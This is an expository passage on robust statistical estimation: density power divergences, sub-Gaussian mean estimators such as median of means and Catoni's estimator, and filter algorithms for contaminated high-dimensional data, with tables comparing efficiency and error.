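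In the Poisson example, the model probability of a count of 20 is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. According to the influence function, contaminating 0.1% of the data with counts of 20 should raise both the mean and the Hellinger estimate by 0.018. The mean does rise by that much, but the Hellinger estimate rises by only about 0.0000003. The prediction would be accurate for the Hellinger estimate only if the contaminated fraction were far below 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is less than one observation in any real sample.

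Lindsay showed that the shape of A determines properties of the estimator that the influence function does not capture. A's behaviour at large residuals determines the breakdown point, which can reach 50%. Its second derivative at zero, the estimation curvature, determines how efficiency and robustness differ from those of maximum likelihood to second order. The curvature is 0 for likelihood and −½ for Hellinger distance. Lindsay also constructed estimators with a 50% breakdown point that match maximum likelihood to second order.

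### The cost of using Hellinger distance

Full efficiency is a large-sample property, and second-order differences from maximum likelihood can matter in small samples. One reason is that minimum Hellinger estimation gives more weight to values that do not occur in the sample. Their residual is −1, for which the Hellinger function is −2, twice the value for likelihood. Small samples lack many values that the model predicts, especially in the tail. For two Poisson counts of 1 and 3, for example, the minimum Hellinger estimate of the mean is 1.86, whereas the sample mean is 2.

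In continuous data, each value usually occurs only once, so the sample fractions r(x) do not estimate a density. The analyst first has to smooth the data, for example by replacing each observation with a small normal curve of standard deviation b, the bandwidth. The estimated density is erratic if b is too small and too spread out if b is too large.

In 1994 Ayanendranath Basu and Lindsay proposed smoothing the model in the same way as the data, so that the smoothing no longer biases the comparison. Smoothing with a normal kernel of standard deviation b turns a normal model with variance σ² into one with variance σ² + b². The analyst still has to choose b, and the amount of data needed for density estimation grows rapidly with the number of dimensions.

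### The density power divergence

Basu, Harris, Hjort and Jones avoided smoothing altogether with the density power divergence, which they introduced in 1998:

d_α(g, f) = ∫[f^(1+α) − (1 + 1/α)·g·f^α + (1/α)·g^(1+α)].

The tuning constant α is positive. As α approaches zero, the divergence becomes that of Kullback and Leibler, and at α = 1 it is the integrated squared difference between the densities. Barick (2026), in *Robust Inferential Methodology for Multidimensional Diffusion Processes*, applies it to random processes observed over time and explains why it needs no bandwidth. The last term does not involve θ, so we can drop it. The middle term is an average over g, which the sample average of f_θ(xᵢ)^α can replace directly. We therefore minimise

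∫f_θ^(1+α) − (1 + 1/α)·(1/n)·Σ f_θ(xᵢ)^α.

Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

(1/n)·Σ f_θ(xᵢ)^α·s(xᵢ) = ∫f_θ^(1+α)·s.

Maximum likelihood adds up the scores of the observations. The density power method first multiplies each score by f_θ(xᵢ)^α, so improbable observations count for less. The right-hand side is the average of the weighted score under the model, and subtracting it keeps the estimate centred on the true value when the data are clean.

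For the mean of normal data with σ = 1, the score is x − θ and the right-hand side is zero by symmetry. The estimator is then an M-estimator with

ψ(r) = r·exp(−αr²/2),

which is the Welsch function that Hammouda and colleagues used for regression. Its variance on clean data follows from two averages over the standard normal distribution:

E[ψ(X)²] = (1 + 2α)^(−3/2),

E[ψ(X)·X] = (1 + α)^(−3/2).

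Dividing the first by the square of the second gives a large-sample variance of

(1 + α)³/(1 + 2α)^1.5

in units of σ²/n. The next table lists the resulting efficiency, together with the sensitivity and the value of the influence function for an observation 4σ from the centre.

| α | Relative efficiency | Premium | Sensitivity (σ) | Influence at 4σ (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 100% | 0% | ∞ | 4.00 |
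| 0.1 | 98.8% | 1.3% | 2.21 | 2.07 |
| 0.25 | 94.1% | 6.3% | 1.70 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 83.8% | 19.3% | 1.58 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 65.0% | 54.0% | 1.72 | 0.004 |

The sensitivity is lowest at α = 0.5. Raising α above 0.5 increases both the variance and the sensitivity, and the only gain is a further reduction in the influence of observations that are already far out. For a normal mean, values between about 0.1 and 0.5 therefore make the most sense, and several methods exist for choosing α from the data.

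At α = 0.22 the estimator is 95% efficient, the same as the Huber estimator with k = 1.345. Its sensitivity is higher, at 1.73σ compared with 1.64σ, as expected from Hampel's optimality result. However, an observation at 4σ has an influence of only 0.90σ, compared with 1.64σ for the Huber estimator.

For the ten sleep differences, with σ set to 0.593 hours as before, α = 0.25 gives an estimate of 1.26 hours. With the clerk's two misplaced decimal points, the estimate is 1.14 hours, almost exactly what it would be if those two values were missing. The Huber estimate was 1.37 hours with and without the errors.

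### How the loss depends on the model

The efficiency lost at a given α can differ greatly between models. For the mean of exponential lifetimes, a similar calculation gives an efficiency of 51% at α = 1. *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model* (Martín, 2026) also studies exponential lifetimes, but in a test where the stress on the devices rises partway through and inspectors only count the failures between visits. The estimates of the logarithms of the two failure rates were 92% and 96% as efficient as maximum likelihood at α = 1, and both exceeded 99% at α = 0.2.

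This is probably because the probabilities of failure in the different intervals are similar, whereas a density falls almost to zero in its tail. Raising similar probabilities to a power gives similar weights, so the method stays close to maximum likelihood and an outlying count keeps more of its influence.

More dimensions make the loss larger. For the mean of a normal distribution in p dimensions with known covariance, the variance of each coordinate rises by a factor of

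[(1 + α)²/(1 + 2α)]^(p/2 + 1).

In ten dimensions, the efficiency is 78% at α = 0.25 and 49% at α = 0.5, because even a typical clean observation is some distance from the centre and so has low density and low weight. Researchers have nevertheless adapted these divergences to models with very many parameters, including neural networks.

### The search for the best divergence

By 2026 statisticians had proposed more than a dozen families of divergences, and chose among them mostly by convenience and experience. Roy, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators*, looked for the divergence with the lowest variance among those that guarantee a required breakdown point. Their class has two constants, α and β, and an increasing function h:

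d(f, g) = h(∫f^(α+β))/(β(α+β)) + h(∫g^(α+β))/(α(α+β)) − h(∫f^α·g^β)/(αβ).

This divergence equals the density power divergence, up to a constant factor, when β = 1 and h(x) = x. When α = β = ½, minimising it gives the minimum Hellinger estimator for any h.

The proof starts from a comparison of two fits to contaminated data, one near the good observations and one that has moved to the edge of the parameter space. If a proportion ε of the data is bad, the overlap ∫f^α·g^β at the good fit keeps at least (1 − ε)^β of its clean value. Roy and colleagues show that the good fit wins for every ε below the required breakdown point ε* if, after a suitable constant is added to h,

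h((1 − ε*)^β·x) ≥ (α/(α + β))·h(x) for all x.

This condition limits how steeply h can rise. For a power function h(x) = x^φ, where φ is an exponent, the steepest choice that satisfies it is

φ* = −log(1 + β/α)/(β·log(1 − ε*)).

By their variance formula, a steeper h gives a lower worst-case variance over possible true densities, so they conclude that this power function is optimal. When β = 0, the optimal function is again a power, with φ* = −1/(α·log(1 − ε*)). Since log(1 − ε*) is negative, φ* is positive in both cases. (The informal version of the theorem in their introduction omits the minus sign for β > 0, which would make φ* negative.)

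With α = β = 1, requiring a breakdown point of 50% gives φ* = 1, which corresponds to the density power divergence. Requiring 35% gives φ* = 1.61, and requiring 5% gives φ* = 13.5. With β = 1 and α below 1, the density power divergence is never optimal under this rule.

### What "universal" means

The formula for φ* contains only α, β and the required breakdown point, so the same exponent applies to every model and every kind of contamination that meets the assumptions. The variance still depends on the model, and the user has to choose α and β. A very small α makes φ* large and the computation unstable. The result does not cover estimators outside the class, such as MM-estimators, or the bias below the breakdown point.

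For the mean of normal data, h has no effect, and the variance with β = 1 is the one in the table above. The new result therefore does not reduce the loss in that case.

The assumptions about contamination are restrictive. The good data must follow the model exactly, and the bad data must move ever further from the good data without becoming arbitrarily concentrated. The model densities must not become arbitrarily concentrated either, so a scale parameter, for example, must be bounded away from zero.

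For location problems, Roy and colleagues prove a breakdown point of 50% in any number of dimensions if the bad data have the same shape as the good data. Their first empirical study illustrates this with normal data and α = 0.5. The bad observations had the same covariance as the good ones and a mean 100 units away. The error remained far below 100 at all contamination levels up to one half, and hardly changed with the dimension. (The covariance matrix they describe, with 0.9 next to the diagonal and zeros beyond, has a negative eigenvalue in three or more dimensions, so the simulation cannot have used it as stated.)

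A tight cluster of bad points does much more damage. The density power estimate of a normal mean in p dimensions maximises the average of exp(−α|xᵢ − θ|²/2), where distances are in standard units. If the cluster contains a fraction ε of the data, the good data contribute (1 − ε)(1 + α)^(−p/2) to this average at the true centre, and the bad points contribute ε at the cluster. With α = 0.5, the estimate moves to the cluster once the cluster contains 45% of the data in one dimension, or 12% in ten.

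### The variance calculation

The second study estimates the scale of a gamma distribution with shape 2 and a true scale of 1, contaminated by gamma data with a scale of 100. Roy and colleagues recorded the proportion of contamination at which estimators with existing choices of h broke down, and used it as ε* to calculate φ*. The table shows two of these comparisons for α = β = 1. The variances are multiplied by n, and the Cramér–Rao bound is 0.5.

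| Function h | Breakdown in the study | Published variance | Variance from the influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (density power divergence) | 35% | 0.803 | 0.80 |
| Power with φ* = 1.61 | 50% | 0.605 | 0.75 |
| log x | 5% | 1.428 | 0.99 |
| Power with φ* = 13.5 | 50% | 0.047 | 0.69 |

The published value of 0.047 is less than a tenth of the Cramér–Rao bound, so it cannot be correct. The variance formula for β > 0 treats the slope of h as fixed, although the slope depends on an average that varies from sample to sample. The last column uses the same paper's influence function, which includes this variation. The proposed estimator still has the lower variance in both comparisons, but the gains are much smaller than published.

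The reported breakdown points also call for caution. The choice of h makes no difference when α = β = ½, yet the study gives the estimator a breakdown point of 5% in some rows and 50% in another.

The error also affects the optimality theorem for β > 0, because its proof uses the same variance formula. That formula is correct for h(x) = x and in problems where h has no effect, but not in general. In the gamma example, the correct variance falls as φ rises to about 6.5 and then increases. Setting φ = 6.5 gives a variance of 0.67 and a guaranteed breakdown point of 10%, both better than at φ* = 13.5, the value the theorem gives as optimal for a breakdown point of 5%. The error does not arise for β = 0, where the variance formula includes the missing terms.

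## Estimating a mean with guarantees at high confidence

Relative efficiency compares variances, and a variance averages the squared error over all possible samples. In the 2010s, statisticians and computer scientists asked instead how small an error an estimator can guarantee with probability 1 − δ, given n observations from any distribution with finite variance. Catoni studied this question in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (2010) for clean data that may have heavy tails. The goal is to estimate the mean without assuming symmetry or a parametric model, so the ordinary median is unsuitable because it can differ from the mean.

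Very small values of δ matter when an analyst makes many estimates and needs all of them to be accurate. Catoni's example is choosing 10 of 100 parameters for a model by comparing estimated losses, which gives about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible choices. For the total risk of a bad estimate to stay at 5%, each estimate can have a failure probability of only 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

### How the sample mean fails

On normal data, the error of the sample mean exceeds σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ/2)/√n with probability δ, and Catoni shows that no estimator can guarantee less for all normal distributions with the same variance. With natural logarithms, this error is at most

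σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n),

which grows slowly as δ shrinks. If we know only that the variance is finite, the general guarantee for the sample mean comes from Chebyshev's inequality. It is

σ/√(δn),

which grows much faster.

With 1,000 observations and δ = 0.002, the sample mean is within 0.098σ of the truth on normal data, but Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that it is within 0.71σ. A distribution of the kind Catoni uses shows that this bound can hardly be improved. Suppose each observation is zero except with probability 1 in 500,000, when it is equally likely to be 707σ or −707σ. About one sample in 500 contains such a value, and its mean is wrong by 0.71σ. In all other samples the mean is exactly right. The sample mean has the same variance as on normal data, so comparing variances would not reveal the problem. At δ = 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only an error below 590,000σ,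 while the formula for normal data gives 0.26σ.

This distribution is extreme, with a kurtosis of 500,000. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015) explain in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* that if the kurtosis is bounded, the sample mean's error stays of the same order as on normal data when δ is well above 1/n, but not when δ is well below 1/n. Someone who wants one 95% interval from 1,000 observations therefore has much less to gain from a new estimator than someone who compares millions of models.

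Devroye and colleagues call an estimator sub-Gaussian if, with probability 1 − δ, its error is at most about Lσ√(log(1/δ)/n), where the constant L is the same for every distribution in the class. For small δ, L must be at least √2, because bounding the sample mean's error on normal data already requires a constant that large.

### Median of means

The median-of-means estimator dates from the 1980s and takes three steps:

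1. Split the data into k blocks of m observations each.
2. Average each block.
3. Take the median of the k averages.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give a short proof that it is sub-Gaussian. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average is within 2σ/√m of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median can miss by more than that only if at least half of the blocks do. We expect at most a quarter of them to miss, and the probability that half or more do so is at most e^(−k/8). Setting k = 8 log(1/δ), rounded up, gives an error of at most

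σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n).

For 1,000 observations and δ = 0.002, this means 50 blocks of 20. The guaranteed error is 2σ/√20, or 0.45σ, compared with 0.71σ for the sample mean. In the example with rare values of ±707σ, one such value changes the average of only one block. The other 49 averages are zero, so the estimate is also zero.

If each block misses with probability 1/4, the exact probability that at least 25 of the 50 miss is 0.012%, about a sixteenth of the bound in the proof.

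### The trimmed mean and Catoni's estimator

Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, drop the log(4/δ) smallest and the log(4/δ) largest observations, rounding up, and average the rest. Removing a fraction ξ of a distribution shifts its mean by at most about σ√ξ, so dropping so few observations causes little bias. The remaining values lie in a bounded range, and their average therefore behaves much like an average of normal data. The guaranteed error is about

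σ[12.2 + 9.7√(2 log(4/δ))]/√n.

In the running example, the estimator drops eight observations at each end, and its guarantee is 1.58σ, which is worse than Chebyshev's guarantee for the sample mean.

Catoni's estimator is an M-estimator. It solves Σψ(λ(xᵢ − θ)) = 0 with

ψ(u) = log(1 + u + u²/2) for u ≥ 0, and ψ(u) = −log(1 − u + u²/2) for u < 0.

The exponential of ψ(u) is never larger than 1 + u + u²/2. The average of that expression depends only on the mean and the variance, so a finite variance is enough to make large errors exponentially unlikely. With λ close to √(2 log(2/δ)/n)/σ, the error is at most

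σ√(2 log(2/δ)/(n − 2 log(2/δ))),

or 0.118σ in the example. This is only 21% above the best possible error for normal data.

The tuning constant λ is 0.117/σ here, and ψ is nearly linear over the range of normal data. An observation at 1σ has 99.8% of the influence it would have on the mean. One at 10σ counts as 9σ, one at 100σ as 38σ, and one at 707σ as 70σ. Huber required a bounded influence function, but Catoni's is unbounded. *Concentration study of M-estimators using the influence function* (2021) attributes the difference to two ideas of what a robust estimator is. Catoni wants to keep as much of a genuine tail as possible, and λ depends on the sample size and δ rather than on the amount of contamination. In simulations with mixtures of two or three normal distributions and 100 to 2,000 observations, Catoni found that confidence intervals could be more than 25% narrower.

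The main drawback is that λ depends on σ. If the user supplies an upper bound for σ, the guarantee holds with that bound in place of σ. Without one, Catoni computes the estimate for a range of assumed variances and combines the resulting intervals.

The next table sets the guarantees for 1,000 observations and δ = 0.002 beside the efficiency of the same estimators on clean normal data.

| Estimator | Guaranteed error, any distribution with finite variance | Relative efficiency, clean normal data |
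|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 0.71σ | 100% |
| Median of means, 50 blocks | 0.45σ | 64% |
| Trimmed mean, 8 dropped at each end | 1.58σ | 99.7% |
| Catoni's estimator, σ known | 0.12σ | over 99.9% |

The trimmed mean has by far the weakest guarantee but loses almost no efficiency on clean data. The large constants in its guarantee come from the proof, and nobody has shown that the estimator can err by 1.58σ as often as the guarantee allows.

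Median of means, the trimmed mean and Catoni's estimator all use δ in their definitions, so a different confidence level gives a different estimate. Devroye and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable if we assume only a finite variance. Suppose a sample contains several unusually large values. If such values are common in the population, the estimate has to include them even at moderate confidence. If they are extremely rare, the estimate has to discount them for a guarantee to hold at very high confidence, and one estimate cannot do both. A single estimator can serve many confidence levels if we know the variance up to a constant factor or if the third moment is finite. In the second case, median of means can use a number of blocks proportional to √n.

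### What median of means loses on clean data

When the blocks are long, their averages are nearly normal, with variance kσ²/n. The median of k such averages has variance (π/2)σ²/n, which is π/2 times the variance of their mean. *U-statistics of growing order and sub-Gaussian mean estimators with sharp constants* (Minsker, 2022) confirms that the same factor applies at high confidence. The probability of an error above σ√(t/n) falls like e^(−t/π) for the median of means, compared with e^(−t/2) for the mean of normal data.

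Median of means therefore has the ordinary median's 64% efficiency on normal data, but lacks the median's advantage on long-tailed data. For the Laplace distribution, where the ordinary median is fully efficient, median of means is only 32% efficient, because averaging within blocks smooths out the sharp peak that makes the median efficient.

The loss comes from using a single division into blocks. Minsker instead takes the median of the averages of all subsets of m observations. With m = 2 this is the Hodges–Lehmann estimator. For general m, the estimator's large-sample variance on normal data is m·arcsin(1/m)·σ²/n, and its breakdown point is 1 − (1/2)^(1/m).

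| Observations in each average, m | Relative efficiency, clean normal data | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (median) | 63.7% | 50% |
| 2 (Hodges–Lehmann) | 95.5% | 29% |
| 3 | 98.1% | 21% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 13% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 99.96% | 3.4% |

At a breakdown point of 6.7%, this estimator is 99.8% efficient, compared with about 96% for a trimmed mean. With m = 20, it is also more efficient than the estimate from 50 separate blocks of 20 and has a higher breakdown point, since 25 bad values among 1,000, one in each of 25 blocks, can ruin the blocked estimate. However, it is biased for asymmetric distributions unless m is large, and 1,000 observations have about 3 × 10⁴¹ subsets of 20, too many to enumerate.

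### Estimators with the best possible constant

Minsker proved that the all-subsets estimator reaches L = √2 in the limit if the distribution has more than 2.62 finite moments and a sufficiently regular density. *Efficient median of means estimator* (Minsker, 2023) describes a later version that first averages the data in small groups and then combines the groups in every possible way. This version needs only slightly more than two finite moments and no condition on the density, but computing it exactly still takes too much computation. Using a random selection of the combinations gives the same large-sample variance, but nobody had proved that it keeps the best constant at high confidence. How fast the constant approaches √2 also depends on the unknown distribution.

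Lee and Valiant (2020), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ*, assume only that the variance is finite, and their estimator does not need to know it. It takes δ as an input and works as follows:

1. Compute a median-of-means estimate κ with log(1/δ) blocks.
2. Find the number c for which Σ min(c(xᵢ − κ)², 1) = ⅓ log(1/δ).
3. Remove the fraction min(c(xᵢ − κ)², 1) of each observation, replace it with κ, and average.

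In total, the estimator removes the equivalent of ⅓ log(1/δ) observations, which is 2.07 when δ = 0.002. This has very little effect on clean data. If the 1,000 observations are normal, c is about 0.002/σ², so an observation at 1σ loses 0.2% of its weight and one at 3σ loses 1.9%. The factor ⅓ corrects for skewness. When large values are rare, their number in a sample roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which has a longer tail on the right. The range of likely counts is therefore centred about ⅓ log(1/δ) above the true average, and the estimator subtracts the difference.

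Lee and Valiant prove that the error is at most (1 + o(1))·σ√(2 log(1/δ)/n), where o(1) vanishes as δ and log(1/δ)/n both tend to zero. No estimator can improve on the constant in that limit. At δ = 0.002 the main term is 0.111σ, compared with 0.098σ for the mean of normal data. Even without the o(1) term, relying on this bound requires 30% more observations than the normal calculation. *Robust and efficient mean estimation* (2020) notes that Lee and Valiant do not discuss the estimator's large-sample distribution, which determines its relative efficiency.

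Oliveira and colleagues go further for the trimmed mean. They show that if the distribution has more than two moments and the number of trimmed observations grows slowly enough, the error closely follows the normal distribution even far out in the tails. A user can then compute an ordinary confidence interval from the trimmed sample, with nearly the length that normal theory predicts.

### Adding adversarial contamination

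Suppose an adversary can now replace a fraction ε of the sample. If we know only that the clean distribution has finite variance σ², the unavoidable extra error is of order σ√ε. For example, let ε = 1% and consider a distribution that equals 10σ with probability 1% and zero otherwise, so its mean is 0.1σ. If the adversary replaces the large values with zeros, the sample looks the same as one from the mirror-image distribution, with mean −0.1σ, corrupted in the same way. Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least 0.1σ for one of the two distributions. If the clean data are known to be normal, the median limits the extra error to 0.025σ.

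Up to constants, this term exceeds the random error once the sample contains more than about log(2/δ) bad values, however large n is. When δ = 0.002, that is about seven bad values. Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, proposed redefining the breakdown point as the number of outliers an estimator can tolerate before its accuracy deteriorates.

de Juan and Mazuelas worked out the contamination error of median of means for several classes of distribution and compared it with earlier results for the trimmed mean. The figures in brackets are for ε = 1%, in units of σ, with all constants set to 1.

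| Clean distribution | Lowest possible order | Median of means | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any with finite variance | √ε (0.100) | √ε (0.100) | √ε (0.100) |
| Tails no heavier than normal | ε√log(1/ε) (0.021) | ε^(2/3) (0.046) | ε√log(1/ε) (0.021) |
| Normal | ε (0.010) | ε (0.010) | ε√log(1/ε) (0.021) |

Catoni-type estimators also achieve the √ε rate under finite variance. In that case, existing guarantees cover contamination of up to 13% for the trimmed mean, 36% for Catoni-type estimators and 40% for median of means.

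Median of means falls short for light-tailed but skewed distributions because lengthening the blocks reduces one error and increases another. The median of an average of m skewed observations differs from the mean by about σ/m. But bad values reach a fraction εm of the blocks, which shifts the median by about εm·σ/√m = ε√m·σ. The two errors are equal at m = ε^(−2/3), where both are of order ε^(2/3)σ.

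Each entry for median of means therefore requires a different block length. With the block length that de Juan and Mazuelas choose for finite variance, the error remains of order √ε even if the data are normal. At ε = 1%, each block contains 40 observations, and about a third of the blocks contain at least one bad value. If all the bad values lie far out on one side, the estimate for normal data shifts by 0.105σ in large samples, about eight times as much as the ordinary median does.

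The trimmed mean adapts to the tails without retuning. Oliveira and colleagues trim εn + log(4/δ) observations from each end and prove that the contamination error is at most a constant times

ν_p·ε^(1 − 1/p), where ν_p = (E|X − μ|^p)^(1/p),

for every p at once. With p = 2 this is σ√ε, and with four finite moments it improves to order ε^(3/4). No estimator can improve on these orders. The user does not have to know how many moments exist, but does have to supply ε.

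With ten bad values among 1,000 and δ = 0.002, the rule drops 18 observations at each end. The trimmed mean always lies between two averages of the clean sample, one without its 8 lowest and 28 highest values and the other without its 28 lowest and 8 highest. On normal data these averages are typically about 0.044σ below and above the centre, which limits how far the adversary can move the estimate. On clean normal data, the trimming raises the variance by 0.8% relative to the ordinary mean.

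### What a rate leaves out

Many of these results leave the constant L unspecified, although the sample size required for a given error and δ is proportional to L². Successive proofs for the same median-of-means estimator lowered L² from about 59 to 32, and then to π in Minsker's large-sample result. A study planned with L² = 32 would use ten times as many observations as the limiting value requires. Most of that excess comes from the proof, but the estimator itself accounts for the remaining gap between π and 2.

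de Juan and Mazuelas say openly that they aim for the best rates and not the smallest constants. With 1,000 observations and δ = 0.002, their rule for finite variance requires at least 691 blocks. Each block then holds one or two observations, and on skewed data the result is closer to an estimate of the median than of the mean. The theorem still holds, because the median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean and the constant is large enough to allow for this.

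Explicit bounds can be just as impractical. In one version of Oliveira and colleagues' trimmed-mean theorem, L approaches √2 for distributions with more than two moments. At δ = 0.002, the theorem's conditions require at least 8 million observations to bring L below 2√2, and about 80 billion to bring it within 10% of √2. The trimmed mean itself performs well with 1,000 observations, where its efficiency on normal data is 99.7%.

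Median of means is optimal by a criterion that ignores constants, but on normal data it loses about three times as much efficiency as the mean deviation that Fisher and Eddington argued over. Anyone choosing between estimators with the same rate therefore also needs to compare their variances on clean data.

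## High-dimensional data and the removal of corrupted points

Many data sets record hundreds of measurements on each subject. If there are d measurements, the mean is a point in d dimensions. The usual measure of error is the straight-line distance between the estimate and the true mean, which combines the errors of all d coordinates. By this measure, several estimators that resist bad data in one dimension do poorly in a hundred dimensions. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below assume that the clean data are normally distributed, with independent coordinates of standard deviation 1.

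### Why one-dimensional remedies fail

The coordinatewise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. On clean normal data it has the ordinary median's 64% efficiency in any number of dimensions. With 10% Huber contamination, an opponent can shift the median of one coordinate by 0.14, and can shift all the medians by that much at once by giving the bad points high values in every coordinate. The combined error is 0.14√d, or 1.4 in 100 dimensions and 4.4 in 1,000. For small ε, the error is proportional to ε√d. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) notes that this estimator has the best possible rate on clean normal data but not under contamination.

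The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the observations. On clean data, its efficiency is 95% in ten dimensions and 99.5% in 100. But its error under contamination can also be of order ε√d, as Diakonikolas and Kane point out. Each observation pulls on the estimate with the same force, whatever its distance. The clean observations lie about √d away in all directions, so moving the estimate by b changes their combined pull by only about b/√d. The estimate therefore has to move by roughly ε√d to balance the pull of the bad points.

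Discarding distant points doesn't solve the problem. In 100 dimensions, a typical clean observation lies at a distance of 10 from the centre. An opponent can place all the bad points in one direction at the same distance, so none of them looks unusually far away. The next table shows the errors in a very large sample when 10% of the points lie at (1, 1, …, 1) and the true mean is zero.

| Estimator | Error in 100 dimensions |
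|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 |
| Geometric median | 1.12 |
| Coordinatewise median | 1.40 |
| Tukey median | at most 0.28 |

The Tukey median does better because it takes every direction into account. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data on one side of any flat cut through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. Under Huber contamination, any cut through the true centre has at least (1 − ε)/2 of the data on each side. If a point is at distance t from the centre, one of the cuts through it has only (1 − ε)(1 − Φ(t)) of the good data on its far side, plus at most ε of bad data. The Tukey median is at least as deep as the true centre, so its error is at most

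Φ⁻¹((1 + ε)/(2(1 − ε))).

This bound does not depend on the dimension, but the Tukey median is NP-hard to compute. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a related method that takes ordinary medians along many directions and combines them with a linear program. The number of directions grows exponentially with d, and 2ᵈ is about 10³⁰ when d is 100.

### The target rate

For a normal mean, the smallest error that any estimator can guarantee is, up to a constant factor,

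√(d/n) + ε.

The term √(d/n) is the sample mean's error on clean data, and ε is the error added by contamination, which is no larger than in one dimension. The two are equal when n = d/ε², or 10,000 observations for d = 100 and ε = 10%. For the coordinatewise median, both errors grow with √d, so with the same ε the bias exceeds the standard error after about 100 observations, as in one dimension.

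Bounded data can be an exception. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, studied observations that are vectors of proportions, such as the vote shares reported by each constituency. A falsified report must still consist of proportions that add up to one, so it can shift the average only a little. They measured error by the total-variation distance, half the sum of the absolute errors in the k proportions. The sample mean attains the best possible rate, √(k/n) + ε, even under adversarial contamination, so there is no trade-off in terms of rates.

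### The filter algorithm

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, gave one of the first polynomial-time methods whose error does not grow with the dimension. (Lai, Rao and Vempala independently found another, with an error that grows only as the square root of log d.) Their filter algorithm does not try to identify every bad point. It looks for groups of points that together could have moved the mean:

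1. Compute the sample mean and the covariance matrix, which gives the variance of the data in every direction.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance.
3. If that variance is not much larger than clean data would produce, return the sample mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, project the points onto that direction and find a distance beyond which there are far more points than a normal distribution allows.
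5. Discard the points beyond that distance, or reduce their weight, and return to step 1.

The method works because bad points cannot move the mean far without increasing the variance. Suppose a fraction ε of the points moves the mean by δ in some direction. These points must lie δ/ε from the true mean on average, so they add at least ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the average squared distance in that direction. With ε = 10%, a shift of 1 adds 10 to an average that would otherwise be about 1. If the bad points are spread in random directions, their effects on the mean largely cancel, and the filter does not need to remove them.

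For example, suppose 10,000 of 100,000 observations in 100 dimensions are bad. Every bad point has the value 3 along one direction v and is otherwise distributed like the good points. The bad points' typical distance from the centre is 10.4, compared with 10 for good points, so nobody could pick them out individually. They shift the sample mean by 0.3. If v is spread evenly over all the coordinates, they shift the coordinatewise median by about the same amount.

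The variance along v is 1.71, whereas a clean sample this size would have a variance of at most about 1.06 in any direction. The filter therefore projects the points onto v. The median of the projected values is 0.14, and about 11% of the values are more than 2.5 from it, compared with 1.2% for clean data. Removing these points eliminates all the bad points and about 1,200 good ones. The variance along v falls to about 0.9, so the filter stops. The error falls from 0.30 to about 0.036, while the mean of the 90,000 good points would have an error of 0.033.

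### Where good data are lost

If the data are clean and the limit in step 3 is high enough, the filter discards nothing and returns the ordinary sample mean. Its premium, in Anscombe's terms, is then essentially zero. Like Gervini and Yohai's data-dependent cut-off, the filter achieves full efficiency because it discards points only when there is evidence of contamination.

However, contamination too mild to trigger the filter stays in the data. For ε = 10%, one published implementation sets the limit at 1 + 3ε·log(1/ε), or 1.69. In the example, bad points less than 2.8 from the centre along v would pass this test and could shift the mean by up to 0.28.

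When the filter removes points, it loses some good ones because the tails of the good and bad data overlap. Diakonikolas and Kane stress that no filter can guarantee that it removes only bad points, but that it can ensure it removes more bad points than good ones. In the example, the cut removes 1.3% of the good data. It also leaves a bias of 0.013, because it is centred on the contaminated median, which is slightly off the true centre.

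An adversary may also have deleted good points, which the filter cannot restore. Removing the top tenth of a standard normal sample in one direction moves its mean by 0.195 and lowers the variance in that direction from 1 to 0.71, which does not trigger the filter. Such deletions are why the filter guarantees an error of order ε√log(1/ε), slightly worse than the target of ε.

### Experiments with large and small samples

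Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, were the first to test the filter thoroughly. The 2016 procedure often removed no outliers when followed literally, because its constants were too conservative. They tuned the cut-off so that the filter discarded between half and one and a half times the expected proportion of bad points. With 10% contamination, 100 to 400 dimensions and 1,000 observations per dimension, the filter's error was almost identical to that of the mean of the good points. The errors of the sample mean and the geometric median kept growing with the dimension.

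They also applied a filter for covariances to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. In an earlier study, the two main directions of variation in these data had reproduced a rough map of Europe. Added noise destroyed the map, and the filter largely restored it. But the filter also removed genuine data, especially from people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The sample included only four people from Turkey, and a filter that relies on variance alone can't distinguish a small genuine group from contamination.

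Data sets often have far fewer than a thousand observations per dimension. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) compares a dozen methods when the number of observations n is close to the dimension d or smaller. The next table gives their average errors for 500 dimensions and 10% contamination. Quantum entropy scoring is a variant of the filter that scores each point on many directions at once. The last row gives the error expected from averaging only the good points.

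| Estimator | Error, n = 500 | Error, n = 200 | Running time, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 2.47 | 2.74 | 0.0002 s |
| Filter, original limit | 13.49 | 17.06 | 0.5 s |
| Filter, adjusted limit | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.2 s |
| Quantum entropy scoring, original limit | 20.81 | 20.88 | 2.7 s |
| Quantum entropy scoring, adjusted limit | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.7 s |
| Semidefinite program, adjusted limit | 1.17 | 1.67 | 1,183 s |
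| Good points only (expected) | 1.05 | 1.67 | |

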